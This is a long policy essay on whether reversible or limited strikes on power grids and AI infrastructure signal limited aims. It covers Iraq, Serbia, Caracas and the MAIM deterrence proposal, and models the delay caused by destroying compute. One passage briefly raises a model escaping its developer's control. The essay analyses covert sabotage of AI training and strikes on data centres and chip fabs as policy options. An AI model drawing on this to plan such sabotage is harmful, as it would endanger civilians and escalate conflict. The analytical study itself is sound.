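In January 1991 an American-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Its air planners wanted to black out the country quickly, but President George H. W. Bush wanted to limit long-term damage to Iraq's economy. The planners therefore decided to attack transformers, switching yards and control buildings but spare the generator halls, so that Iraq could restore power sooner after the war.

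The pilots did not keep to this plan, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). The coalition attacked about 18 power stations and nine separate transformer stations, and eventually made almost 88% of Iraq's generating capacity unavailable. At the power stations, it hit boilers and generator halls about as often as transformers and switching yards.

Some of the reasons were mundane. The clearest memorandum on the policy did not reach all the units involved until early February, after they had bombed most of the big stations. American targeting officers had also learned to prefer large aiming points, and a generator hall is much bigger than a transformer.

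Planners also feared that Iraq would restart its power stations before the war ended. When a hydroelectric station at Samarra began working again in late January, the coalition bombed it. An attacker who wants a blackout to last despite repairs has to strike repeatedly or destroy equipment that cannot be repaired quickly, and the second option becomes more tempting as the war goes on.

Sparing the generators was also a poor sign of modest aims. Some planners hoped that blackouts in Baghdad would weaken Saddam Hussein's hold on the country and help bring about a change of regime. They assumed that he would not survive a decisive defeat for long, and that the coalition could then give a new government the parts to restore power. In June 1991, Gellman reported in *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* that the bombing appeared broader in purpose than the wartime briefings had suggested. However,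 the coalition stopped after liberating Kuwait and did not march on Baghdad.

The U.S. Air Force survey found no hard evidence that the blackout had disrupted the leadership or changed popular attitudes towards Saddam's regime.

The loss of power harmed civilians because Iraq needed electricity to purify water and treat sewage. In May 1991 a Harvard team reported sharp increases in cholera, typhoid, gastroenteritis and malnutrition among Iraqi children. William Arkin of Greenpeace cited an estimate of 70,000 to 90,000 civilian deaths above the normal rate between April and December, mainly because of the lack of power for water and sewage treatment. Greenpeace estimated that the bombs themselves had killed 2,278 civilians.

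The U.S. Air Force survey denies that the coalition was mainly responsible for the later deaths. It blames the Iraqi government for giving its officials priority for goods and for refusing the UN's conditions for selling oil. The estimate of later deaths relies on a household survey, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the blackout from those of sanctions and the uprisings that spring. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the later deaths would outnumber the immediate ones by about three to one.

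Iraq repaired its grid faster than expected. In February 1991 an Iraqi engineer predicted that restoring full power to Baghdad would take at least a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year*. By the hot summer of 1992, the city was running its air conditioners without blackouts. This was still far too slow for people who had needed clean water in 1991.

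### Serbia in May 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdraw his forces from the Serbian province of Kosovo. A month later, according to Human Rights Watch, alliance leaders widened the target list to include military industry, news media and other strategic sites.

In early May NATO blacked out much of Serbia by dropping conductive filaments on the grid. Its spokesman, Jamie Shea, said the lights had gone out across 70% of the country and NATO now had its finger on the light switch. RFE/RL reported little material damage. Most of Serbia soon had power again, but the supply was unstable, and officials gave priority to hospitals, waterworks and bakeries.

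Shea was describing a hostage target. NATO had shown that it could turn off the power, and had left the grid intact enough for Milošević to want to protect it. But Serbian workers soon needed only about four hours to clear the filaments, so each attack caused a much shorter blackout.

Later that month NATO switched to explosives. Bennett and Coll (1999) reported in *NATO Warplanes Jolt Yugoslav Power Grid* that NATO had attacked Serbia's five main transmission stations over three nights, that about 80% of Serbia had lost power, and that repairs would take weeks. A news summary from OHR (1999), the international office overseeing Bosnia's peace agreement, put the share at 70% of Serbian territory. RFE/RL (1999) reported that Belgrade's water reserves fell below 10%. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* estimates that the whole campaign destroyed 35% of Serbia's electric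 power capacity.

NATO said the Yugoslav army needed electricity for its command systems. Shea added that if Milošević wanted his people to have water and electricity, he only had to accept NATO's conditions. The army's dependence on electricity explains why NATO would want a blackout, but not why it gave up the filaments. It probably gave them up because repairs had become faster.

Yugoslav officials plainly saw a difference between the two kinds of attack. On 27 May, a statement published by Serbia Info (1999) contrasted the grid's earlier, short collapses with the new destruction of power lines, transformers and stations. It warned that engineers would not be able to restart the system after further attacks, and called the result a humanitarian and ecological catastrophe, though the government wanted foreign sympathy and had reason to exaggerate.

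NATO used both reversible and destructive attacks in pursuit of the same limited aim. Its main demands about Kosovo did not change when it switched to explosives, so the switch does not show that Belgrade thought NATO's aims had grown. Milošević accepted terms in early June, when Russia had stopped backing him and NATO was openly discussing a ground invasion, so the blackouts were at most one of several pressures on him. He was still president when the bombing ended.

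### The Caracas blackout

Before dawn on 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump said the city's lights had gone off because of "a certain expertise we have". Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) links this remark to a probable cyber operation. Latin Times reports that planners timed the blackout for the early hours partly to limit the risk to civilians.

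The outage was probably not purely a cyberattack. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes visible damage to at least three substations, which the experts it consulted thought could explain the outages without any hacking. Airwars (2026) also lists two damaged substations and quotes the state power company on the lines it lost. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* notes that American officials have not explained what their cyber forces did.

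The blackout was very mild compared with those in Iraq and Serbia. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer and digital-rights advocate, told CyberScoop that only a few areas lost power, some for minutes and others for a couple of hours. Yet its purpose was to help soldiers seize the head of state, so a Venezuelan official who took the short outage as a sign of limited aims would have learned by morning that this was wrong.

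### Does reversibility show restraint?

After a reversible attack, the attacker can still stop the harm, and the victim can see whether it has stopped. If power returns and stays on, the government still has a working grid to lose and therefore a reason to negotiate. War on the Rocks lists reversibility among the features of cyberattacks that may dampen escalation. But the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* finds no basis in research for expecting cyber operations to calm a crisis between nuclear powers.

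The victim learns whether a blackout was reversible only after it ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government puts the probability that its attacker has limited aims at 0.5 and thinks both kinds of attacker equally likely to cut its power. The blackout then leaves that probability at 0.5. Suppose also that an attacker with unlimited aims would follow the blackout with an assault before morning 80% of the time, and one with limited aims 10% of the time. If morning comes without an assault, the probability of limited aims rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. But the government may have to decide during the night whether to launch its missiles, while its radars are on emergency power and before anyone has inspected the substations.

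Reversible damage to the grid can also do permanent harm elsewhere. A hospital patient who depends on a machine may not survive an outage that engineers fix in six hours, and a city can run out of clean water within days. A government whose people are dying has little reason to see the attack as limited just because its transformers are intact.

Repeating the blackouts weakens the signal further. A single short blackout may be a warning, but nightly blackouts amount to a siege even if none does lasting damage. I think reversibility is better evidence of how much harm an attacker wants to do on a given day than of its ultimate aims. A reversible outage is more reassuring if the attacker has told the victim what it is for, ends it when promised and attacks nothing else.

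### Does the means of attack matter?

Victims may respond less harshly to a hacked power station than to a bombed one, even if the damage is the same. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this idea in an experiment, apparently the one they published in 2019 as *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*. They gave almost 1,100 Americans descriptions of an attack on US critical infrastructure, varying how severe the effects were and whether the attacker used a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear weapon.

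Kreps and Schneider report in Good Authority that when the attack killed thousands of people, 42% of participants supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. The effects alone therefore did not determine support for airstrikes. The reason is unclear. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a deadly cyberattack, doubt who was responsible, or find hacking less frightening than bombs. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) also consider the cause unclear in *Responding to Uncertainty*.

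The experiment supports the idea that a cyber-induced blackout is less provocative than bombing the same grid. It does not test reversibility, because a cyberattack can wreck equipment, and NATO's aircraft caused short blackouts without wrecking much. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and they decided how to respond rather than judging what the attacker wanted. A cyberattack drew the least support for airstrikes, but about two in five participants still wanted them when thousands had died.

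An attack's effects still matter a great deal. In another experiment, *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans supported retaliation in kind against cyberattacks. The World's *Ladder theory, part II* (2022) quotes their finding that support for harsher responses rose steadily with the perceived severity of the attack, with "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks. An attacker therefore cannot count on there being a level of disruption below which nobody will want to retaliate.

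Secrecy has mixed effects too. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed American military cadets about attacks that a state could deny, including cyberattacks. The cadets were more likely to favour escalation after a deniable attack than after an undeniable one, but they chose milder forms of it. A deniable blackout might therefore make retaliation more likely but a large war less likely.

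### Cutting the power to an AI cluster

An AI cluster can use as much electricity as a city, and supporters of MAIM include power plants among possible targets for sabotage. But a short blackout would barely slow most AI projects.

Many data centres have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that can run for a day or more. Operators may provide less backup for chips that only train models, since they can pause training more easily than a service with millions of users. Some companies generate their own electricity on site, as xAI has done with gas turbines in Memphis. A cluster that could run entirely on its own turbines might be barely affected by a failure of the public grid. To stop it, an attacker would have to go beyond interrupting the grid supply and disable the company's own power station.

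If the power does fail, the company loses only a little of its work. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's progress that lets training resume from that point. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, but it still spent more than 90% of that time training effectively. A sudden loss of power to a whole site would, however, take longer to recover from than one broken chip.

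The Serbian figures give a rough idea of how many blackouts would seriously delay a project. To delay it by 30 days, or 720 hours, an attacker would need to cause 48 outages of 15 hours each, or 180 if the operator learned to recover in four hours. The true numbers would be somewhat lower because training also takes time to restart after each outage, but the attacker would still have to cut the power repeatedly for months. Long before the delay reached 30 days, the company would probably have bought more generators or moved the work elsewhere.

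A temporary cut could still serve as a warning. It would show that the attacker could reach the cluster's power supply, and it would leave the cluster intact to bargain over. An attacker who feared that a model was escaping its developer's control might also hope to gain a few hours, although a blackout at one site would not stop copies running at another.

The victim might miss the warning, because power failures also happen by accident. Claiming responsibility would remove that doubt but also tell the victim whom to punish. A government that recognised the attack might suspect that the blackout was cover for something worse, such as the theft of model weights, the sabotage of the chips or a wider military attack. It would have a recent example in Caracas. A private message like the one Israel's prime minister sent to Assad after bombing his reactor might help, but the victim would need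 to receive it within hours and have some reason to believe it.

Cutting power would look less limited if the cluster shared its grid with a city. The data centre might switch to its generators while nearby homes went dark and the waterworks ran short of power. The public would then see an attack on civilians that had barely affected the AI project, and its government would have trouble describing the attack as narrow even if it wanted to. A separate power supply would make it easier to confine the harm to the company, but harder to interrupt power briefly without physical damage.

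Destroying a cluster's large transformers could delay the project much longer than a reversible power cut, if the owner had no spares and no other source of power. A wait of two to three years would be a serious setback in a field that changes month by month. The victim's government could reasonably see the destruction as an attempt to keep the country permanently behind, even if the attacker had wanted to stop only one training run. The government would probably give the cluster priority for new transformers, so towns that needed the same equipment would have to wait longer.

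## Could an attack on an AI project be narrow and still work?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on an attack that can stop one dangerous project without starting a larger war. The attack has to be more disruptive than a short blackout but look less hostile than wrecking a cluster's electrical transformers.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that a state with sole control of an AI system far beyond human ability could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of such a system could endanger everybody. Rivals would fear both outcomes, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expected this, none would have much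 reason to bid for dominance.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state threatens to make a rival's AI project fail before it is finished, rather than to ruin the rival's society after it has attacked. In theory, that is a limited aim. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought AI projects were so easy to sabotage that MAIM already described the position of the leading AI powers.

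### From spying to open war

The paper's example of an escalation ladder for such attacks begins with espionage to find out what a rival is building and where. Spying damages nothing, but an attacker needs the same information to choose its targets, so a government that catches the spies may wonder what they were preparing.

The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with training so that the finished model performs badly. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. Such sabotage can be very narrow, but it can't signal limited aims while it stays secret, because the victim may blame its own engineers. A victim that discovers it will have trouble working out how much else the attacker has tampered with.

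If covert methods fail, the attacker moves to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and then to physical attacks on the same places. The paper describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary. At the top of the escalation ladder, states threaten assets unrelated to AI or begin conventional or nuclear escalation. By then the choice of targets would no longer show that the dispute was about one project.

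An attacker could keep the same aim as it escalated, but its motive would make that hard to believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, restates MAIM as three claims, the first of which is that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence. That fear makes China's threat of sabotage credible, since a government will take large risks to survive, but it also makes restraint less credible. If American officials believed China was that frightened, they could hardly expect it to stop after attacking one data centre while the project continued elsewhere.

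### Three proposed limits

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested several ways to keep sabotage from growing into a war. One was to build large data centres far from cities, as governments had done with missile silos. An attacker could then destroy a cluster without killing many people. McNamara's no-cities doctrine was also meant to limit civilian deaths.

The defender would have to pay to move its clusters away from populated areas, and its rival would then feel freer to attack them. A government that wanted its rival to hesitate might prefer to leave its clusters in the suburbs. Companies also choose sites for their electricity, land and network connections, and would probably resist moving so that a foreign attack would kill fewer people.

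The paper also proposes that governments agree on the ladder in advance, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack on a cluster for the start of a wider war. Such an agreement would help with the hardest part of a reversible attack, that the victim must judge it before it is over. But a government that publicly accepts that a cyberattack is a minor step has partly agreed to tolerate one. American planners in the 1970s also considered explaining their limits to Moscow beforehand, though they had no assurance that Moscow would observe them.

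Their other proposal was to separate dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services, with some form of inspection to confirm the difference. Rivals could then attack only the dangerous projects. Schelling's work suggests that sparing a whole class of targets is easier to recognise than sparing particular buildings. But many of the chips that answer customers' questions can also train or test a new model, and the change may not be visible from outside. Inspectors would have to keep checking what the chips were doing, while anyone can check a geographic limit, such as a river, by seeing where the bombs fall.

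### Which project, and in which building?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, objected in *Refining MAIM* that the proposal left its red lines unclear. One possible line is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research themselves and each improvement speeds up the next. MIRI thought this might be hard to detect and might leave rivals too little time to respond, so it argued for drawing the line earlier.

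The earlier an attack comes, the less evidence there is that the project was dangerous, and the more the attack will look like an attempt to hold back the victim's whole technology industry. A later attack is easier to justify but may come too late. Israel faced a similar choice with unfinished reactors. Automated research is also likely to arrive gradually, as companies hand more of the work to AI, so a line drawn there would resemble the numerical limits that Schelling expected enemies to have trouble recognising.

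Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, doubts that rivals could observe one another well enough. Radars and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a satellite photograph of a data centre will not reveal what the chips inside are computing.

The attacker also has to know which site matters. Israel had to find only one building at Osirak, but an AI company can spread its work over several data centres and keep copies of its model weights in others. Suppose an attacker knows only that the dangerous project is at one of five sites. If it bombs one at random, it will miss the project four times out of five. If it bombs all five, it will also hit four data centres that may have been running hospital records or online shops. The victim will then judge the attacker's aims by the loss of all five, even if the attacker wanted to destroy only one project.

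Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that foreign intelligence agencies can learn a good deal about AI companies, which have many employees and imperfect security. They also argued that deterrence does not require perfectly clear red lines, and that governments can make them clearer by talking to each other.

Their reply is fairly strong as a defence of deterrence, because a cautious government that is unsure where the line lies may stop well short of it. But uncertainty helps much less once an attack has happened. A victim that does not know which line it crossed cannot tell how to prevent the next attack, and it may conclude that the attacker objects to its having advanced AI at all. After the Tonkin Gulf reprisal, Hanoi similarly could not connect the American raid to anything it had done on 4 August. Good intelligence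 would not fully solve this, because the attacker might be unable to reveal its evidence without exposing its sources.

### A model of destroyed computing power

These arguments do not show how much an attack that hit the right targets would accomplish. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* estimates this for attacks on computing power alone.

The model begins with a goal, the effective compute a country needs to train a particular system. Effective compute combines the amount of calculation with the efficiency of the software, so a method that achieves the same result with half the calculation doubles effective compute. The goals come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and include the effective compute needed to train a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligence.

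The study takes its forecast of growth in the world's computing power from the researcher Romeo Dean. It uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, to help estimate each country's share and how that country divides it among clusters. The study starts with an estimate that China has about 14% of the world total and lowers this to 9% by the date of the attack, on the assumption that China will have lost some of the access to foreign chips it gets through imports, smuggling and remote rental. Another model, also from the AI Futures Project, is used to estimate how much faster software improves when researchers have more computing power.

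The study then removes some of a country's computing power, runs the forecast again and measures how much later the country reaches the goal. It varies the share destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the chip supply chain, whether the attacks continue, and whether the country pools its surviving chips.

| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Delay in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | 50–90% of the country's existing computing power, at roughly a few dozen sites | Very little |
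| Minimal, supply chain | Leading chip fabs and the plants that package their chips, probably ten sites or fewer | Nearly ten times as long at its peak, but much shorter if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Data centres and supply chain together | Not much longer at its peak, but still useful at later dates |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of new computing power every month | Longest |

The study suggests treating a physical attack as a delay of roughly one to five years. In its scenarios, attacks in the last year of development delayed superintelligence by at most three years.

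Attacks on data centres have so little effect because most of the computing power that a country with growing capacity will use does not exist yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 units, triples its total every year, and loses 90 units in an attack. Over the next year 200 new units arrive as planned, so the country has 210 units instead of 300, a shortfall of 30%. A year later the shortfall is only 10%. The attack would delay a goal that requires 300 units by about three months, and a goal that requires only the original 100 by about seven months.

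Destroying the chip fabs prevents the country from getting new chips. That matters greatly if its AI project is years from its goal, but hardly at all if it already has the chips it needs. So an attack on the fabs, which has the shortest target list, works best before anyone has seen a dangerous system, when a government would find it hardest to justify. Once the danger is plain, the attacker has to strike dozens of data centres.

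### When the victim pools its chips

A government that had just lost much of its computing power would probably take control of the rest. In the study's model, the government can give 90% of the surviving chips, and 90% of all later ones, to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all its computing power for AI research. Pooling chips this way nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike in the model.

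Pooling can make an attack on the supply chain backfire. Suppose the leading company has 25 of the country's 100 units when an attacker destroys the fabs. No existing chips are lost, and pooling raises the company's total from 25 to 90. If the company had been tripling its computing power every year, it would have needed about 14 months to reach that level without the attack, so for more than a year the attack would leave the dangerous project better equipped than it would otherwise have been. The study gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use. The blockade might frighten the US government into giving its leading laboratory more chips than the laboratory would have bought in that time.

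Moving chips to the leading laboratory after an attack would also undo the proposed separation between dangerous projects and consumer services. An attacker might plausibly spare a data centre that runs a chatbot at first. But if the government then gives that data centre's chips to the laboratory, it becomes part of the project the attacker wanted to stop. The attacker now has a reason to bomb it, even if its only aim is still to stop that project, and the victim will see the attacker's target list grow, as North Vietnam did.

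### How much depends on the assumptions?

The study assumes that the victim keeps building at full speed, but acknowledges that investors and insurers might refuse to back new data centres that a foreign power had promised to destroy. The delay would then be much longer unless the government paid instead, which it might well do if it had come to regard AI as vital to its security.

The victim probably could not hand over 90% of the surviving chips, at least at first, because they would belong to different companies, sit in different places and differ in type, and engineers would need time to make them work together. But the result does not depend on the exact figure. In the example above, a government that pooled only half of the country's chips would still double the leading company's supply.

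The forecasts of software progress are less certain, and they affect the late attacks most. If AI systems greatly speed up research, the victim can make up for lost chips with better methods, and a late attack delays the victim only briefly. If progress depends more on large experiments than it does in the model, losing a cluster would slow the victim for longer. The study also covers only successful strikes and does not model air defences, missed targets or retaliation. Its count of several dozen targets is therefore conservative, and a single site might contain several halls that the attacker would have to destroy separately.

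An attack by China would be harder than one by the United States. China would have to reach many more clusters, most of them across an ocean, with forces less able to fight so far from home. China would also damage its own chip supply, because it depends on chips designed by the American company Nvidia and made in Taiwan.

These uncertainties could change the estimated delay by a year or more, but they have much less effect on the conclusion that a small attack would achieve little. According to the study, a strike on a handful of sites would be easier to present as limited and to combine with an offer to negotiate. But a strike on a handful of data centres would barely change the victim's timetable. Continuous attacks on every new data centre would delay the project longest, and they would amount to an open-ended air war against a nuclear power's main industry.

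The study leaves out the possibility that the victim chooses to stop. Even a small attack that did little damage could serve as a warning by showing the victim what it still had to lose. Syria is not known to have built another reactor after the raid on Al Kibar, but Assad could pretend that nothing had happened. Neither the United States nor China could easily do that after losing a famous data centre, and a government that expected AI to decide its future would have a strong reason to continue in secret, as Iraq did. The study predicts that the victim would move its work into hardened sites under military control.

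Attacks on computing power are also only one part of MAIM. The study does not test whether cyberattacks or economic sanctions could deter a rival, and it suggests that less escalatory threats might still work. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for repeated covert sabotage. Such sabotage could be narrower than bombing, and the damage could be harder to undo by buying replacements because the company would not know what to fix. Companies would adapt to sabotage too, by isolating their clusters from outside networks and screening their staff.

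### Preparing to intervene

In the United States, discussion of attacks on AI projects has moved from deterrence theory towards practical preparation. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets closer. AGI usually means a system that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration.

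CNAS recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out what might lead Washington to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and how. It also recommends tracking the inputs that AGI requires, opening diplomatic channels on AI, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The recommendations in the executive summary do not mention bombing data centres.

Press accounts of the full report put much more weight on force. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". It also reported that he considered infiltration and hacking by whichever state had fallen behind, and thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Other coverage reported that he asked Washington to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, hacking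 or military force could keep China from reaching AGI first, with military options including strikes on data centres before China succeeded. He also described bombing as a major threshold that the two countries had never crossed.

At an online event in early September, Stokes urged American agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. That request for planning falls well short of advocating an attack. Even so, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, called strikes based on how China might use its data centres in future "the height of recklessness". Officials in Beijing might also have trouble telling a think tank's contingency plan from American policy.

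Two of the report's other arguments weaken the case for an early attack. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost. If that is right, a state that falls behind has more time to respond than MAIM suggests, and less reason to think its survival depends on stopping one training run. The report also warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, so a government might never have a clear moment when a limited attack would be both justified and useful.

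Diplomacy could make the proposed limits a little more realistic. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Either government could use such a channel to warn the other before an attack or to explain one afterward, though neither has said it would.

A scenario exercise could also examine how China would interpret an American attack, if the players representing the Chinese government saw only what Beijing would see, such as damaged buildings, failed computers and American statements. After each move, they could say what they thought Washington wanted, and then how they would respond.

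## What would hitting clusters, chip factories or model weights signal?

No state is known to have bombed a rival's AI project to stop it. The nearest evidence comes from the 2026 Iran war, when Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and a missile destroyed a bank's computing centre in Tehran. These centres ran banking apps and payrolls, and nobody has reported that they were training an advanced AI model. But observers inferred several different aims from the same few strikes, and anyone interpreting an attack on an AI cluster would have the same difficulty.

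### The Amazon data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. It was unclear whether Iran had aimed at that building and missed, or had been attacking something else.

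Two of the three groups of data centres that AWS runs in the Emirates went offline for more than a day. Banking, payment and delivery apps stopped working across the region. EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and the food-delivery company Talabat soon recovered, as businesses moved their services to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia.

The data centers took much longer to recover than most of their customers did. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 disrupted services in the Emirates and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, the company said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones, according to Haranas' *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Its Bahrain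 region was effectively offline, and it was still replacing equipment.

### Iran's changing reasons

Iran's explanation for attacking data centres changed during the war. The news agency Fars first said Iran had hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy forces (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The Guards said American technology companies helped to plan assassinations in Iran, and they threatened to attack the companies' facilities after any further assassination. Two days later, according to Ynet's *Iran claims wave of strikes on US tech giants*, the Guards said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai in response to an attempt to kill a former foreign minister, and an Amazon one in Bahrain in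 response to the death of a militia commander. Dubai denied the Oracle attack. Amazon was not on the published list, so the list did not reliably show which companies Iran would spare.

In July the Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain. Satellite images later showed damage at two sites there, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Iran said it chose them because Amazon supported American military operations. BTW Media points out that the AWS region in Bahrain was already down. The missiles therefore interrupted little or no service, and Iran probably wanted to punish Amazon or discourage it from rebuilding.

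The Tonkin Gulf reprisal hit the same kind of boat that had attacked the American destroyer, so observers could infer the reason from the targets. Nobody could have inferred from a damaged data centre in Bahrain that Iran was responding to a commander's death in Iran, so the message depended entirely on Iran's statements, which kept changing.

Iran also used an unfinished AI cluster as a hostage target. In a video released on 3 April, a Revolutionary Guards general threatened that if the United States bombed Iran's power and desalination plants, Iran would strike Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the cluster's first section was due to open by the end of the year. The United States never carried out the general attack on power stations, so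 the threat was never tested.

### One set of strikes, several aims

RUSI's analysts found three plausible reasons for the March strikes. Iran may have wanted to make the Gulf look unsafe for investors, to disrupt or learn about military computing, or to make ordinary people feel the war when they could no longer pay for things. They said all three could apply at once.

Other analysts emphasised different parts of that list. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran was trying to frighten investors away from the Gulf's AI projects. The Modern War Institute thought Iran was punishing American companies and their customers, and threatening more attacks if it did not get what it wanted. Kahn's article stressed that the American military runs some of its work, including Anthropic's AI model Claude, on AWS.

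These explanations have different implications for when the attacks would end. If Iran wanted to disrupt American military operations, it would have little reason to attack data centres after a peace agreement, but a wish to stop its neighbours from becoming a centre for AI would still give it a motive in peacetime.

The military explanation is the weakest. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings were used for military work. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, American rules also require military contractors to store government data in the United States or on American bases unless an official grants an exception. The economic explanation fits the targets better, although Soliman thinks the attempt failed. In May the Emirati ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology. An ambassador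 courting investors would probably have said this anyway, but one large American investor also confirmed a $20 billion data-centre partnership in Qatar.

The victim's government might decide that the attacker's aim hardly matters. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding urged Washington to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, and to meet the policy's first test with "decisive force". Under that policy, an attacker that destroyed one such company's cluster could expect a military reply even if American officials believed its aims were limited.

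### A bank's computers in Tehran

On 11 March a missile destroyed the digital security centre of the state-owned Bank Sepah in Tehran, killing several employees. The bank was processing salaries for Iran's armed forces at the time, according to American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat*.

Stopping soldiers' pay could be a narrow military aim, but Geopolitical Monitor described the strike as part of a broader American and Israeli campaign to weaken the Islamic Republic through its banks. The disruption that followed does not show which aim the strike had, because online services at Bank Sepah and another state bank had begun to fail the day before. The Jerusalem Post reported an apparent cyberattack, and IranWire doubted that the loss of one building could have caused such widespread disruption.

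In public, Iran treated the strike as an attack on its economy. A military spokesman said the enemy was "forcing our hand" to attack banks and economic centres linked to the United States and Israel. The same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Guards listed as targets 29 technology sites in four countries, belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and four other companies. SMEX, a digital-rights group, quoted the news agency Tasnim as saying that Iran's legitimate targets would expand as the conflict became an "infrastructure war". But Iran had attacked Amazon ten days earlier, so it was at least partly using the loss of the bank's computers to justify something it was already doing.

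### When may a state attack a data centre?

The law of armed conflict has no separate category for buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians, which are often called "dual-use". The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains that an object is either a military objective or civilian. A data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* that militaries often use the label to justify attacks on civilian buildings.

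The legal test applies to the particular building. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) said that legality depends on what the facility is doing "at the specific moment", which is hard to establish when cloud companies can move work between sites. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is therefore not enough to make an Amazon building a lawful target. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

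Iran's first explanation fails this test, because an attacker has to establish what a building is used for before attacking it. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Just Security, slightly more cautious, concluded that they were unlawful unless armed forces were using those data centres or almost certainly would.

Lawyers also disagree about whether an attacker must weigh the loss of civilian servers when it strikes a data centre that serves an army. The United States and Israel hold that it need not, because the army's use makes the whole building a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must still take the civilian loss into account.

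A state would have trouble justifying an attack on a commercial training run under either view. Just Security argues that a data centre must be in current or planned military use to be a lawful target, and that having trained a military model in the past is not enough. The fear that a finished model might give a rival a military lead seems too speculative to qualify. If the two countries were not already at war, the attacker would also have to justify using force at all.

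### Clusters

A cluster is the most direct target for a state that wants to stop one AI project, but the victim may lose much more than that project. OpenAI plans to both train models and serve users at Stargate UAE. An attacker that wanted only to end a training run there could also shut down services for millions of people, and outsiders cannot see which chips are training models and which are serving users.

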